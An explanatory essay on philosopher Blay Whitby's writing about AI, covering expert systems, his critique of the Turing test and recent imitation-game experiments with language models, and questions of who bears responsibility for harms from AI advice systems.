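# Blay Whitby's early writing on artificial intelligence, responsibility and moral advice

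## Who Blay Whitby is and what kind of AI he was writing about

Blay Whitby is a British philosopher and technology ethicist at the University of Sussex who has written about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. Most of his work concerns the duties of the people who build and use AI. Two later papers address the narrower question of whether people will accept moral judgements from a machine. When he began writing about AI, its main commercial form was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to give advice or a diagnosis.

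Whitby graduated in philosophy, politics and economics from New College, Oxford, in 1974. The publisher's note to Whitby (1996), *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, also lists an MA in philosophy and an MSc in knowledge based systems from Sussex. "Knowledge based system" was another name for an expert system, so he had studied the engineering as well as the philosophy. He had also been in the Royal Air Force and in industry, and had worked in research and research management at the SEAKE Centre of Brighton Polytechnic. Richard Ennals (1989), in *Book Reviews*, traced the outlook of Whitby's first book to this mixed background.

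The background to that book is the choice British AI researchers faced in 1985 over whether to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Many experts thought the shield technically infeasible. Ennals recalls a British Computer Society meeting that December on the professional issues raised by taking part, and new groups for computing and social responsibility at Edinburgh, Imperial College and Sussex. He had written a partisan book on the affair himself, and found Whitby's "more detached, tentative and philosophical".

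By 2003 Whitby was a lecturer at Sussex and had taught AI for nearly two decades. Middlesex University awarded him a doctorate for a thesis called *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2003, or in 2004 according to the *Blay Whitby* entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. By then he had been publishing on the subject for at least fifteen years. A later *Biography* also lists advisory work for the European Commission, the British Computer Society and a parliamentary group on AI. He is now an associate in informatics, according to the University of Sussex's *Blay Whitby* page.

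### The writings in order

- 1988: *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism*, a book for people working in AI, on military funding, the law, the workplace and a code of conduct.
- 1990, in print 1996: *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, a talk and then a book chapter, against making the imitation of human beings the aim of AI.
- 1991: *Ethical AI*, a four-page opinion piece in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*.
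- 1996: *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the legal, moral and social sides of the technology, written for readers without special training.
- 2003, reissued 2008: *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide*, a short introduction that runs from industrial uses through robots and psychology to philosophy.
- 2007 online, 2008 in print: *Computing Machinery and Morality*, a journal article on when, if ever, people would accept a moral judgement made by a machine.
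- 2011: *On Computable Morality*, a chapter in the collection *Machine Ethics*, on machines as moral advisors and whether anyone should control or ban work on them.

Both papers on moral advice came after the two main books, four and eight years after the *Beginner's Guide* first appeared, so we shouldn't assume the books make the same arguments. But *Reflections* had already dealt with the subject, in two chapters on the computer representation of moral reasoning that fill 25 of its 127 pages.

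*Reflections* also seems to be partly a collection of earlier pieces. Three of its chapters share their titles with the Turing test paper, the 1991 opinion piece and a 1993 article on ethics in virtual reality. Whitby had probably formed some of the views in the 1996 book by about 1990, when expert systems were still the obvious example of AI in practical use.

Whitby also wrote a few shorter pieces. *Professionalism and AI* (Whitby, 1988) called on people working in the field to take professional standards seriously. Whitby and Oliver (2000) considered the old fear that machines will dominate human beings, and concluded that this was possible but neither inevitable nor probable.

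### How an expert system works

The clearest account from the period is John Fox's *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, which opened the first issue of *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in March 1984. Fox worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund and took most of his examples from leukaemia and related diseases.

Computers had helped with diagnosis before. The older programs stored numbers, typically the probability of each symptom given each disease, and a formula such as Bayes' rule turned a patient's symptoms into a probability for each possible diagnosis. An expert system stores statements that a doctor could read. Here are three of Fox's rules, slightly reworded:

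1. If the patient has anaemia, then the patient needs an iron supplement.
2. If the patient has anaemia and an enlarged spleen, then the patient needs further investigation.
3. If the patient has an enlarged spleen and unevenly enlarged lymph nodes, then Hodgkin's disease (a cancer of the lymphatic system) is possible.

The rules, together with plain facts such as "leukaemia is a kind of cancer", make up the knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, determines which rules to apply and when.

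Suppose a doctor types in that a patient has anaemia and an enlarged spleen. Rules 1 and 2 both apply, but they lead to different treatment. Following Rule 1 could do harm, because an enlarged spleen may be a sign of a serious disease that iron tablets won't treat. The engine therefore needs a way to rank its rules. Here Rule 2 should take precedence because it is more specialised, so the program recommends further investigation.

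Rule 3 is half satisfied, since the program has no information about the lymph nodes. What happens next depends on the design. A "data driven" engine starts from the facts it has, applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches a firm recommendation. It leaves Rule 3 unused. A "goal driven" engine works backwards from a conclusion it has to establish, such as Hodgkin's disease. It checks the "if" part of the rule, finds that one item is missing, and either searches for another rule that could supply it or prompts the doctor for it.

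"Possible" is vague, and some systems attached numbers to their conclusions. Fox quotes a rule from MYCIN, an early program for identifying infections. If an organism comes from a blood culture and has grown both with and without oxygen, it is probably facultative (able to live either way), with a certainty of 0.8, but it might be anaerobic (living without oxygen), with a certainty of 0.2. Further rules then raise or lower these figures.

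This procedure does not test the rules against the world. Without rule 2, the program would recommend iron for the same patient and give no sign that anything was wrong. Fox acknowledged that a system's power came from the quality and completeness of its knowledge base, and that the programs of the day could manage only fairly routine work. They were nevertheless in use. His list of British applications includes corrosion analysis and packaging, where a bad answer mostly costs money, but also medical diagnosis, advice on social security benefits and the assessment of claims to British citizenship. Whitby's own examples in 2007 included patient care and benefit entitlement.

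### Who contributes to the advice

When an expert system prints "further investigation needed", at least four parties have contributed to that output: the specialist, the knowledge engineer who writes the rules, the seller and the user. *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's survey of British companies from about 1987, describes well how these parties divided the work.

The specialist supplies the rules of thumb. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins wanted this to be someone who does the job and whose colleagues regard him or her as the authority. They warned that managers tended to put forward somebody from head office with no recent experience of the job. Part of a program might rest only on one person's description of his or her own habits, as long as other specialists found it plausible.

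The knowledge engineer turns what the specialist says into rules that the computer can apply. Some specialists wrote their own rules. More often the specialist and the engineer worked together, and the specialist could follow the program's reasoning and correct it. Sometimes the engineer interviewed the specialist and then wrote the program separately, which left the specialist less able to check the result. One practitioner advised engineers to present the expertise and never suppose it was their job to improve it. This is hard to do, because somebody writing the code has to decide whether rule 2 outranks rule 1, which is a medical question.

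British firms mostly bought a "shell", an expert system with an inference engine but an empty knowledge base, to run on a personal computer. Consultants and software houses also built whole systems for clients. The seller of a shell might know nothing about the subject the finished system would advise on. The user types in the facts, reads the advice and decides whether to act on it. If a doctor misjudges the size of a patient's spleen, the system applies all its later rules to a false fact.

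These were small projects that typically took between three months and two years of one person's work, and the most experienced companies in the survey had eight to twelve systems in use. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins flatly denied that the systems did anything resembling human reasoning. Some systems were widely distributed, however. Oil companies, for example, had sent programs to more than a hundred sites. According to the survey, this carries a far greater responsibility than giving a program to the expert's close colleagues, who presumably know when to distrust it.

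### From written rules to learned models

The boom ended in the late 1980s, when expert systems lost credibility and the firms that made them declined, according to Fox (1992) in *Methodologies for knowledge engineering*. Whitby (2003), in *The Myth of AI Failure*, thought it a mistake to conclude that AI had failed. He blamed the trouble on the cost of getting knowledge from the world into the program, which had made expert systems almost impossibly expensive. By then he was writing about much more than expert systems, and he argued that AI had spread unnoticed inside other products, from programs that analyse financial transactions to computer games.

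In the same paper he wrote that machine learning, as researchers first conceived it in the 1980s, had proved an impossible goal, but had produced a useful by-product in data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large databases. That judgement has dated badly. Today's large language models get their abilities from training on enormous amounts of text, which adjusts billions of numerical weights inside the model, rather than from rules that engineers write down from what specialists tell them. A doctor who disputes an expert system's advice can ask to see the rule behind it, but a language model has no such rule to inspect. Whitby had noticed part of this contrast by 2011, when he remarked in *On Computable Morality* that conventional rule-based systems may be more predictable than other kinds of AI.

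### Advice, decisions and blame

Most expert systems gave advice, and a person made the decision. A decision support system recommends a decision that a person is formally free to reject, while an automatic decision takes effect by itself. The same rules can be used for either. For example, a benefits office could use a program to identify claimants who don't qualify and let a clerk check the file and disagree, or it could let the program's output stop the payment directly.

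Users formally had the final say, but a clerk with a long queue, or one who cannot see how the program reached its answer, is poorly placed to challenge it. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that some corporate computing departments had no particular wish to make the system's reasoning clear to its users.

*Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that in American product liability cases, a skilled professional between the product and the patient can break the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. In 2016 Congress also distinguished sharply between medical software that acts alone and software that acts through a professional. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to call its product "support", however the product is used in the clinic.

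That point is about legal liability, where the law requires someone to pay compensation or face punishment for a harm, whether or not they are morally to blame. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of praise or blame for an action and its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes moral responsibility from other kinds, and that it overlaps with liability and accountability.

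An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of the fault that liability typically involves. The person's act must have caused the harm, the person must have purposely or negligently made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm must be of the sort that the act made likely. The entry distinguishes fault from capacity, which is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, to reason about them and to control one's conduct accordingly.

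If rule 2 is missing from the knowledge base, a patient with anaemia and an enlarged spleen gets iron tablets, and a serious disease goes undetected for months. If the specialist carelessly forgot to mention the exception, all three of Feinberg's conditions seem to hold. The seller may have to pay even after taking every reasonable care, where the law imposes liability for defective products without proof of fault. If the patient had no serious disease, a doctor who noticed the spleen and followed the program anyway was still careless and deserves some blame, but there is no injury to compensate. The program helped to bring about the result in the way a faulty thermometer might, and it has none of the capacities on the list.

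Lawsuits of this kind were a concern when Whitby wrote his early pieces. *Expert Systems* (1990), an article in *MIS Quarterly*, warned that many promoters of the technology might be overlooking the legal risks, and that knowledge engineers, specialists and users could all be sued for negligence or under product liability law.

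## Why AI should be built as tools and openly debated

In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby mainly argues that people neglect the effects of computers because they rarely see them at work. Older machines were noisy and spectacular, but a computer under the bonnet of a car or inside a washing machine works in silence, and Whitby thought that its less tangible effects went unexamined, especially where AI was involved. He also thought that the ideas that reshape people's lives, which for centuries came from religion and the arts, now come mainly from science and technology. Almost everybody makes some decisions that affect what a technology does to people's lives, so the discussion should be wide. Whitby also raises questions in the book about blame and legal personhood.

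The argument is stronger for programs like those that gave advice on social security benefits than for a washing machine, because little depends on how a washing machine times a rinse. A claimant whose payment stops gets a letter, but can't object to a faulty rule without knowing that a program applied one. The specialists who wrote the rule may never hear of the case.

### A beginner's guide and a defence of the field

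*Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* gave general readers enough knowledge to join the debate about AI. The 2003 edition opens with a chapter called "What is AI?" and leaves philosophy until the fifth and last chapter. Whitby's examples range from chess-playing computers to tiny robotic insects. The bookseller calls his treatment of the controversies "unsensational" in its summary, but the publisher promises an "enthralling" journey and mentions *Terminator* in its description.

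The published praise is warm. The roboticist Noel Sharkey liked the way Whitby made clear "what AI is not", the philosopher Andy Clark called the book careful, critical and balanced, and Margaret Boden called it a "must". But the publisher picked these comments, and some came from people with ties to Whitby. Boden was a founding dean at his university, and Clark had co-edited the collection that contains Whitby's chapter on the Turing test. The comments show that people in the field trusted the book, but they are very little evidence of what beginners thought of it.

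In *The Myth of AI Failure*, from the same year, Whitby addressed people who thought the field had achieved nothing. He blamed two groups for the myth. In his view, philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus assumed that AI was trying to produce machines indistinguishable from people, and then easily showed that it had failed. Researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who favoured building up from simple autonomous systems, had in his view disparaged earlier approaches to make their own look better. Whitby also called the wild forecasts of some leading AI figures "reprehensible".

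His reply separates AI as a science from AI as a technology. The science studies every form of intelligence, including that of animals and machines. He compared researchers who put human intelligence at the centre to astronomers who put the earth there. The technology, he argued, should exist only to improve people's lives, and he saw little reason to manufacture more human intelligences when about six billion already existed. His main example of success was data mining. Its developers combined symbolic, neural and evolutionary techniques in a single package, although supporters of each had been calling the others hopeless.

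Whitby counted AI's successes so generously, though, that the field could hardly have failed. He thought it reasonable to treat all modern computing as AI technology, because pioneers such as Alan Turing had wanted to understand human intelligence.

The paper is also in tension with *Reflections*. In 2003 Whitby treated the fact that AI works unnoticed inside other products as a measure of its success, whereas in 1996 he had given it as the reason people neglect AI's effects. Both can be true, but then the engineers who best follow his advice will also build the systems the public is least likely to discuss.

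### How a game became a goal

Whitby thought the idea that AI is an attempt to copy people came from a misreading of Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing described an imitation game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer, and tries to work out which is which. Commentators renamed it the Turing test, and many took it for an operational definition of intelligence, under which any machine that passes the test is intelligent.

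Whitby divided the paper's influence into four periods. From 1950 to 1966 it inspired everybody in AI. From 1966 to 1973 it distracted researchers from more promising work, and from then until 1990 it distracted mainly philosophers. In 1990 he consigned it to history. He admitted that the dates were somewhat arbitrary. Two of them come from programs that seemed human to some users: ELIZA (1966), which kept a conversation going largely by turning the user's remarks into questions, and PARRY (1972), which simulated a paranoid patient. The last is the year of the colloquium where he gave the talk.

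An all-or-nothing test doesn't show researchers trying to build an intelligent machine what partial success would look like, so they can't tell whether this year's program is closer than last year's. It also doesn't directly indicate how to succeed. People who rely on it can come to think, without good reason, that a machine must be either fully intelligent or not intelligent at all, and that the best approach is to copy human beings.

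Whitby thought that the misreading had put three false assertions into circulation:

1. Intelligence in a machine is, or includes, the ability to deceive the person talking to it.
2. The best way to define intelligence is through an operational test such as the imitation game.
3. Work on a machine that would do well in the game is genuine, and perhaps useful, AI research.

He argued against the first by pointing to ELIZA, which fooled people more successfully than much cleverer programs. He said that work of that kind investigates how to produce illusions in human beings. He argued against the second by citing writers including Robert French, who had argued that the game detects cultural similarity and not general intelligence. He added that if passing were even a necessary condition of intelligence, we would be prepared to use the game to judge people's intelligence, and we aren't.

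He thought the third assertion did the most damage. He conceded that few researchers would agree with it if it were stated boldly, but said that it influenced them at a "subconscious or subcultural level", which makes the charge hard to check. His examples are a handful of conversation programs, and he doesn't show the amount of better research they displaced. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, also denied that passing the test was a sensible goal and thought that loyalty to Turing's vision was harming the field.

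### Birds, aircraft and workbenches

Whitby's positive case rests on an analogy with flight. Otto Lilienthal and other aviation pioneers studied birds in detail, but imitating them directly produced little progress. Working aircraft came from a better grasp of aerodynamics. Whitby wrote that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied earlier experiments, tested carefully, and understood that a pilot has to control an aircraft as well as get it off the ground.

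Aircraft then helped people understand birds. In 1928 many biologists still believed that a soaring bird rose because the sun heated the air inside its hollow bones. That year a young pilot disproved this by climbing in a glider on a column of rising warm air. Nobody has built a machine that could pass for a bird, but this hardly matters. Aircraft cross long distances, as birds do, and engineers also use the science of flight for jobs that no bird does, such as controlling a spacecraft as it re-enters the atmosphere.

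On this view, AI needs an account of intelligence that does not refer directly to humans or machines, much as aerodynamics gives a general account of flight. Whitby offered only a small part of such an account, suggesting that an intelligent thing must be able to form clearly discernible goals, which ELIZA could not do.

Whitby warned that engineers who concentrate on imitating human abilities are building "intellectual statues" when people need "intellectual tools". A tool succeeds by letting people do more, and it needn't resemble them to do that. He imagined a sort of workbench for the mind, or systems that run by themselves and that people hardly see. Fox's medical rules are tools in this sense. They are useful if they catch an enlarged spleen that a busy doctor has overlooked, and chatting like a colleague wouldn't make them better at catching it.

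His reasoning was partly commercial. Buyers quickly adopt a technology that does what existing ones can't, but are slow to adopt a marginal improvement. Natural intelligence is not in short supply, so an imitation of it should sell badly. He also thought that imitation was unlikely to lead to safe applications, and that a machine able to pass the full test could have "dangerous side-effects", though he didn't say there what they might be.

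### What people do when they call something intelligent

Whitby admired Turing's paper and wanted people to read it differently. Codebreakers before and during the war had used patterns in the German Enigma machine's messages to work out how it was built. Whitby thought Turing applied the same idea to people in the imitation game. In the first version, the hidden players are a man and a woman, who obviously differ physically, and the questioner has only their typed answers. If a computer can take a place in the game and do as well, its physical make-up can't matter much to whether it thinks.

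He also read the paper as an inquiry into human attitudes, specifically how people would describe a machine that did well in the game. Their description would be partly a moral judgement about how to treat the machine, because people think they have obligations towards intelligent things. Whitby also made the stronger suggestion that a thing may have to meet certain moral and social criteria before anyone can properly call it intelligent. In a note, he added that he did not mean that these criteria alone should settle the matter, and he left open how much they should count.

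Suppose two programs diagnose leukaemia equally well, but one can also hold a good conversation. Whitby observed that people are more at ease attributing intelligence to things they can talk to. They may well call the talkative program more intelligent and feel worse about switching it off. He thought this made any operational test with human judges very unattractive.

### Proudfoot's defence of Turing

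Whitby wrongly claimed that Turing was always careful to say "the game", and that the word "test" came from commentators. Turing repeatedly refers to the game as a test, as a student who came across the passage in an undergraduate AI course pointed out in *Misreading the Turing Test, or stumbling around in Blind Alleys* (2011).

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot gives a fuller defence in *The Turing Test* (2024), arguing that Turing offered the game as a "criterion" for thinking. A machine that does well can think, but one that does badly may be able to think too. Such a criterion isn't a definition, and Turing said in 1952 that he didn't want to give one. So Whitby was right that Turing supplied no operational definition, but Turing could still have been proposing a test.

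Proudfoot also answers the complaint that the test is all or nothing. An experimenter can make the machine's task easier or harder by changing the human player, for example to someone younger or less fluent. She grants that nobody knows whether a graded series of games would give researchers the help Whitby wanted in getting from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

Another objection is that the Turing test is too narrow because it looks only for human intelligence. Proudfoot replies that this depends on what we mean by "thinking". The objection is good if the word covers insects as well as people, but not if human beings are the standard for thinking, as a metal bar in Paris once was for the metre. Whitby chose the broader meaning when he defined AI as the study of all forms of intelligence, but he gave no argument that Turing had to do the same.

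Proudfoot and Whitby are closer on human attitudes. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot starts from Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept" and defends a "response-dependence" reading of his criterion. On this reading, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it in the imitation game. Whitby saw the same theme in Turing and took it as a reason to stop using the game as a test.

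### The forecast and the experiments

Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer after five minutes. Whitby thought it safe to assume that this wouldn't happen by the end of the century and probably never would. He particularly doubted that computers could succeed just by having enough memory and speed.

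He was right about the century but otherwise wrong. In a public online game run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, against 66 per cent for real people (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). They then ran a randomised experiment in which each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and humans 67 per cent (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024).

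In 2025 Jones and Bergen used the three-player game. Each questioner held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, questioners chose it over the person 73 per cent of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA 23 per cent. GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona.

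Five minutes is a short time limit. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, set no limit, and all but one of their participants identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. However, GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the five minutes come from Turing's own prediction, which Whitby dismissed. The successful models were also very large general-purpose systems that nobody had designed for the game, which is close to the route Whitby thought least likely.

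The same experiments support some of Whitby's other arguments. In 2023 ELIZA, a program from 1966, did slightly better than GPT-3.5, which scored 20 per cent and was far more capable by any ordinary standard. A researcher who relied on these scores would have ranked GPT-3.5 below ELIZA. Jones and Bergen found that participants mostly based their verdicts on linguistic style (35 per cent) and on social and emotional traits (27 per cent). The scores do show, however, that the test can register partial success, contrary to the first defect Whitby alleged.

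Many experts now share Whitby's low opinion of the Turing test. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball reports that almost all the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper judged the test "pretty meaningless". The problem, according to Ball, is that people readily project minds onto mindless things.

### Is imitation still a poor design goal?

A machine's success in the imitation game doesn't show that anyone should want to build machines that seem human. Whitby argued against imitating humans both as a method of building AI and as a feature of the finished product, and one argument has held up better than the other.

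Whitby's advice against imitating human performance has aged badly as a guide to method. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is imitation in a fairly literal sense. Their builders had no theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics, yet they produced tools more versatile than anything Whitby described. Written text is human performance, so his objection applies to these models even if, as a defender could say, they copy what people write and not how people think, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

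His advice about products holds up better if we distinguish conversing with users from pretending to be a person. A program that takes instructions in ordinary English can still be a tool, and it doesn't have to seem like a person to do its job. Whitby underestimated how useful such a program would be. Companionship apps are a harder case for him. A writer for OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, gives the example of Replika, which offers users a virtual companion. Resemblance to a person is much of what the customer wants here, so there turned out to be a market for products that imitate people after all.

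The danger Whitby left vague is also easier to describe now. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer review the research and conclude that the latest chatbots communicate as well as most people or better. They worry about machines so seductive that users don't realise they are artificial. If Whitby was right that the word "intelligent" has moral implications, a humanlike manner can also lead users to feel they owe a program something, whether or not it has any other claim on them.

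Developers have some control over how humanlike their systems seem. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) describes an automated way to measure how humanlike a model's behaviour is, and its results matched the perceptions of 1,101 people who talked with AI systems. A company could use such a measure to keep the plain English while removing the suggestion of a person behind it, or to make an AI companion more convincing.

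Chatbots are visible, so people can argue about them as *Reflections* recommended. But the same kind of model could sort benefit claims in a back office, and claimants would have no more reason to notice it than the computer in their washing machine.

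## Who answers for what an AI system does

A claimant who finds out that a program stopped a benefit payment will want to know who should answer for it. Whitby began with the people who build such programs. His *Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* (1988) followed the quarrel among British researchers over the Strategic Defense Initiative. Ennals's review in *Book Reviews* describes two camps. One held that professional ethics could serve as a smokescreen that spared people from thinking about the ethics of their own actions. The other held that a professional has duties beyond those of an ordinary citizen.

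Suppose an engineer thinks the missile shield can't work, but the grant is lawful and the engineer does competent research with it. The first camp would say the engineer has nothing more to answer for, while the second would say the expertise that lets the engineer see the flaw is also a reason to speak up about it.

Ennals praised the book's "calm and measured analysis" and the range of questions it set out. Those he discussed include whether commercial secrecy differs in kind from military secrecy, and whether a professional may deliberately disable the part of a system that explains its reasoning to the user. But he found "handbook" somewhat misleading because Whitby did not work through any hard cases, so the book would hardly prepare a graduate for decisions that might come within weeks of starting work. He also wanted a practical alternative for researchers who refuse military money,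 since they need something else to work on and the people they are refusing control much of the funding.

Ennals's demand for an alternative is a lot to ask of a philosophical book, and he conceded that the published case studies hadn't supplied one either. His complaint about hard cases is fairer. It is easy to agree that professionals should be responsible, but harder to decide which of five people should have noticed a missing rule. His list of suitable cases included an engineer who discovers financial malpractice at a defence contractor, and the question of who is to blame when a medical expert system is defective.

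### Codes of conduct and legal persons

In *Professionalism and AI*, also from 1988, Whitby expected pressure from several directions for a code of conduct to show that people in AI were working responsibly. He thought such codes would be "largely worthless" unless people at the "sharp end" of AI wrote them. Three years later, his opinion piece *Ethical AI* cited the existing codes of the British Computer Society and its American counterpart, the Association for Computing Machinery.

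There is a good case for letting practitioners write the professional code of conduct, since the person who built a system may be the only one who knows that no second specialist checked its rules. But that person could lose a contract by admitting it, and the engineers who took money for missile work were practitioners too. Nearly three decades later, Whitby (2015) wrote in *Automating medicine the ethical way* that the information technology industry had historically shown "rather low standards of ethics and social responsibility".

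In *Reflections*, Whitby also asks who is responsible when a computer suggests a course of action that leads to injury, and what legal and moral duties the programmers have. He raises the misuse of information by people who want to repress or displace others. Misuse differs from injury by bad advice because the system may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The owner is then clearly responsible, but it is unclear how much of that responsibility the engineers share, as it was with the missile shield.

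Another question in the book is whether a computer that really embodied intelligence could be a person with legal rights. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, sue and be sued, without requiring anyone to believe that a company has a mind. So a legislature could make a program a legal person without settling whether it was intelligent. Legal personhood would do little for someone the program had injured unless the program also had money or insurance to cover the damages. It might even help the makers, who could argue that the program was liable instead of them.

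*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists *Reflections* among early writings on the subject. It also quotes Chris Fields, an information scientist who argued in 1987 that highly intelligent systems were more than "mere" tools, even if less than citizens. Writers on these matters knew one another's work. Whitby (1999) reviewed Stacey L. Edgar's *Morality and Machines*, another book on computer ethics, and Edgar reviewed *Reflections* in the same journal issue.

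Whitby's own answer on responsibility is clearest in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017), which he wrote with thirteen others. *Principles of robotics* states that a robot is a tool and is never legally responsible for anything. Whitby and Joel Parthemore addressed the moral side of the question in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (2012), where they denied that existing machines meet the conditions for being moral agents.

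### Five people and a missing rule

To work through Ennals's medical case, suppose a hospital buys a program like Fox's, with the rule about enlarged spleens missing. A doctor enters a patient's anaemia and enlarged spleen and prescribes the iron the program recommends. Six months later another doctor diagnoses leukaemia, which is now harder to treat.

The specialist who supplied the rules knew about the exception and controlled what the knowledge engineer heard. Experienced doctors do many things without putting them into words, so forgetting to mention one in an interview is understandable. Approving the finished rules without reading them would be much worse. If the engineer never showed them to the specialist, the engineer bears most of the blame.

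The engineer may not have known what an enlarged spleen means, but knew that he or she wasn't a doctor. The engineer also controlled the testing. A trial on a few hundred old patient records that included the final diagnoses might well have shown the system recommending iron tablets to someone with leukaemia. An engineer who skipped that trial to meet a deadline can't use ignorance of medicine as an excuse.

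Blame and liability differ most clearly for the seller, who may have to pay even without having done anything wrong. If another hospital had complained about the same omission in the spring, the seller would have been the only party who knew about both hospitals and could have warned everyone. It would then deserve blame for keeping quiet, even if no patient had yet been harmed.

The hospital chose the program, decided who would use it, set the length of appointments and controlled how much the doctor's judgement counted. Fox later described MATE, a system that advises teams treating cancer patients. The team remains responsible for every decision, but he pointed out that little more than a "flick of a switch" would let the software operate without human supervision. A hospital that made this change would take over the doctor's responsibility, and it already takes on part of that responsibility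 if it keeps the doctor in charge but allows only five minutes per patient.

The doctor is easy to blame, because the doctor felt the spleen and was the last person who could have stopped the treatment. According to an article from BCS (formerly the British Computer Society), once a hospital has blamed a nurse or doctor, the problem seems solved and the hospital saves the cost of investigating its computers. The article's contrasting example is General Motors, which recalled four million cars in 2016 over a bug suspected of causing one death.

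How much blame the doctor deserves depends partly on what the screen showed. The doctor was careless to ignore the warning if "enlarged spleen: no rule found" appeared next to the recommendation. But if the screen showed only "iron supplement", and the spleen was mentioned two pages back, the designer helped cause the mistake. In his 2015 chapter, Whitby listed responsibility for human errors caused by poor user interfaces among the long-standing unresolved debates in the ethics of information technology.

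The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". The designer is typically at fault, but the user's act causes the harm, so neither seems to meet all of Feinberg's conditions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the entry discusses, recommends assuming that somebody is responsible unless careful consideration shows that the malfunction was no one's fault. The philosopher John Ladd adds that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out another's.

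Ladd's point shows another difference between compensation and blame. The patient's losses add up to a fixed sum, so the more the seller pays, the less the hospital has to pay. Blame isn't divided this way, because the doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce the engineer's.

### When nobody could have predicted the mistake

All these judgements depend on somebody being able to find the missing rule. Matthias (2004), whose argument in *The responsibility gap* is about machines that learn, accepted that this is possible with expert systems, since anyone with access can inspect and correct their rules.

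The argument starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently. With ordinary products, the maker passes this control to the user through the operating manual. Candles have no written manual, but everybody knows what they normally do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

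No manual can do this for a machine that changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had altered its own settings since installation. Some mistakes are also unavoidable when a machine learns by trying things out. If the machine uses a neural network, it has no rules that anyone could inspect.

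Matthias argued that people often can't supervise such machines, which may work too fast or have better information than their operators. He also thought giving up the machines was unrealistic. Society would therefore face harms for which it could not justly hold anybody responsible.

In a variation on the leukaemia case, the hospital replaces its program with a network trained on thousands of old patient records. The network also recommends iron, but this time no rule is missing, the specialist labelled every record correctly, and the engineer trained the network competently. It is no longer obvious what anyone involved should have done differently.

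But Matthias concludes too quickly that if nobody could predict this error, nobody can answer for it. A drug company can't tell which patient will react badly to a medicine, but we still expect it to find out roughly how many will and to warn doctors. Matthias considers statistics of this kind and dismisses them because they don't guarantee that no errors will occur. People rarely have such guarantees, though, and we still blame them for taking risks they should have measured.

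Another of Matthias's examples, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, also weakens his argument. It is meant for places without a senior pathologist, and its designers made it favour false alarms because missing a cancer is more dangerous. They couldn't foresee each wrong diagnosis, but they did choose which kind of mistake it would mostly make. They can explain and defend that choice, or take the blame if it was a bad one. Matthias concedes something similar in a note, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

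A smaller gap remains. If the makers tested the network thoroughly, the hospital knew its error rate and monitored the results, and the doctor had no reason to doubt the advice, then perhaps nobody deserves blame for what happened to the patient. But Matthias says the same about a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, so blameless accidents don't require a learning machine. Learning probably makes them more common. If the machine keeps changing after the tests, it is also harder to tell whether an accident was blameless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem.

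### Deciding who is responsible beforehand

Whitby and his co-authors drafted the *Principles of Robotics* in September 2010 at a retreat run by two British research councils. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but rejected them because those laws tell robots how to behave, whereas the law should address the people who design and use robots. Their second rule says that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The fifth says that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

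Boden and colleagues suggested a register for the fifth rule. They thought robots should be treated like cars, which all have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like cats, whose owners don't have to register. The designer and the user could still share liability for an accident, but the injured person could start by consulting the register.

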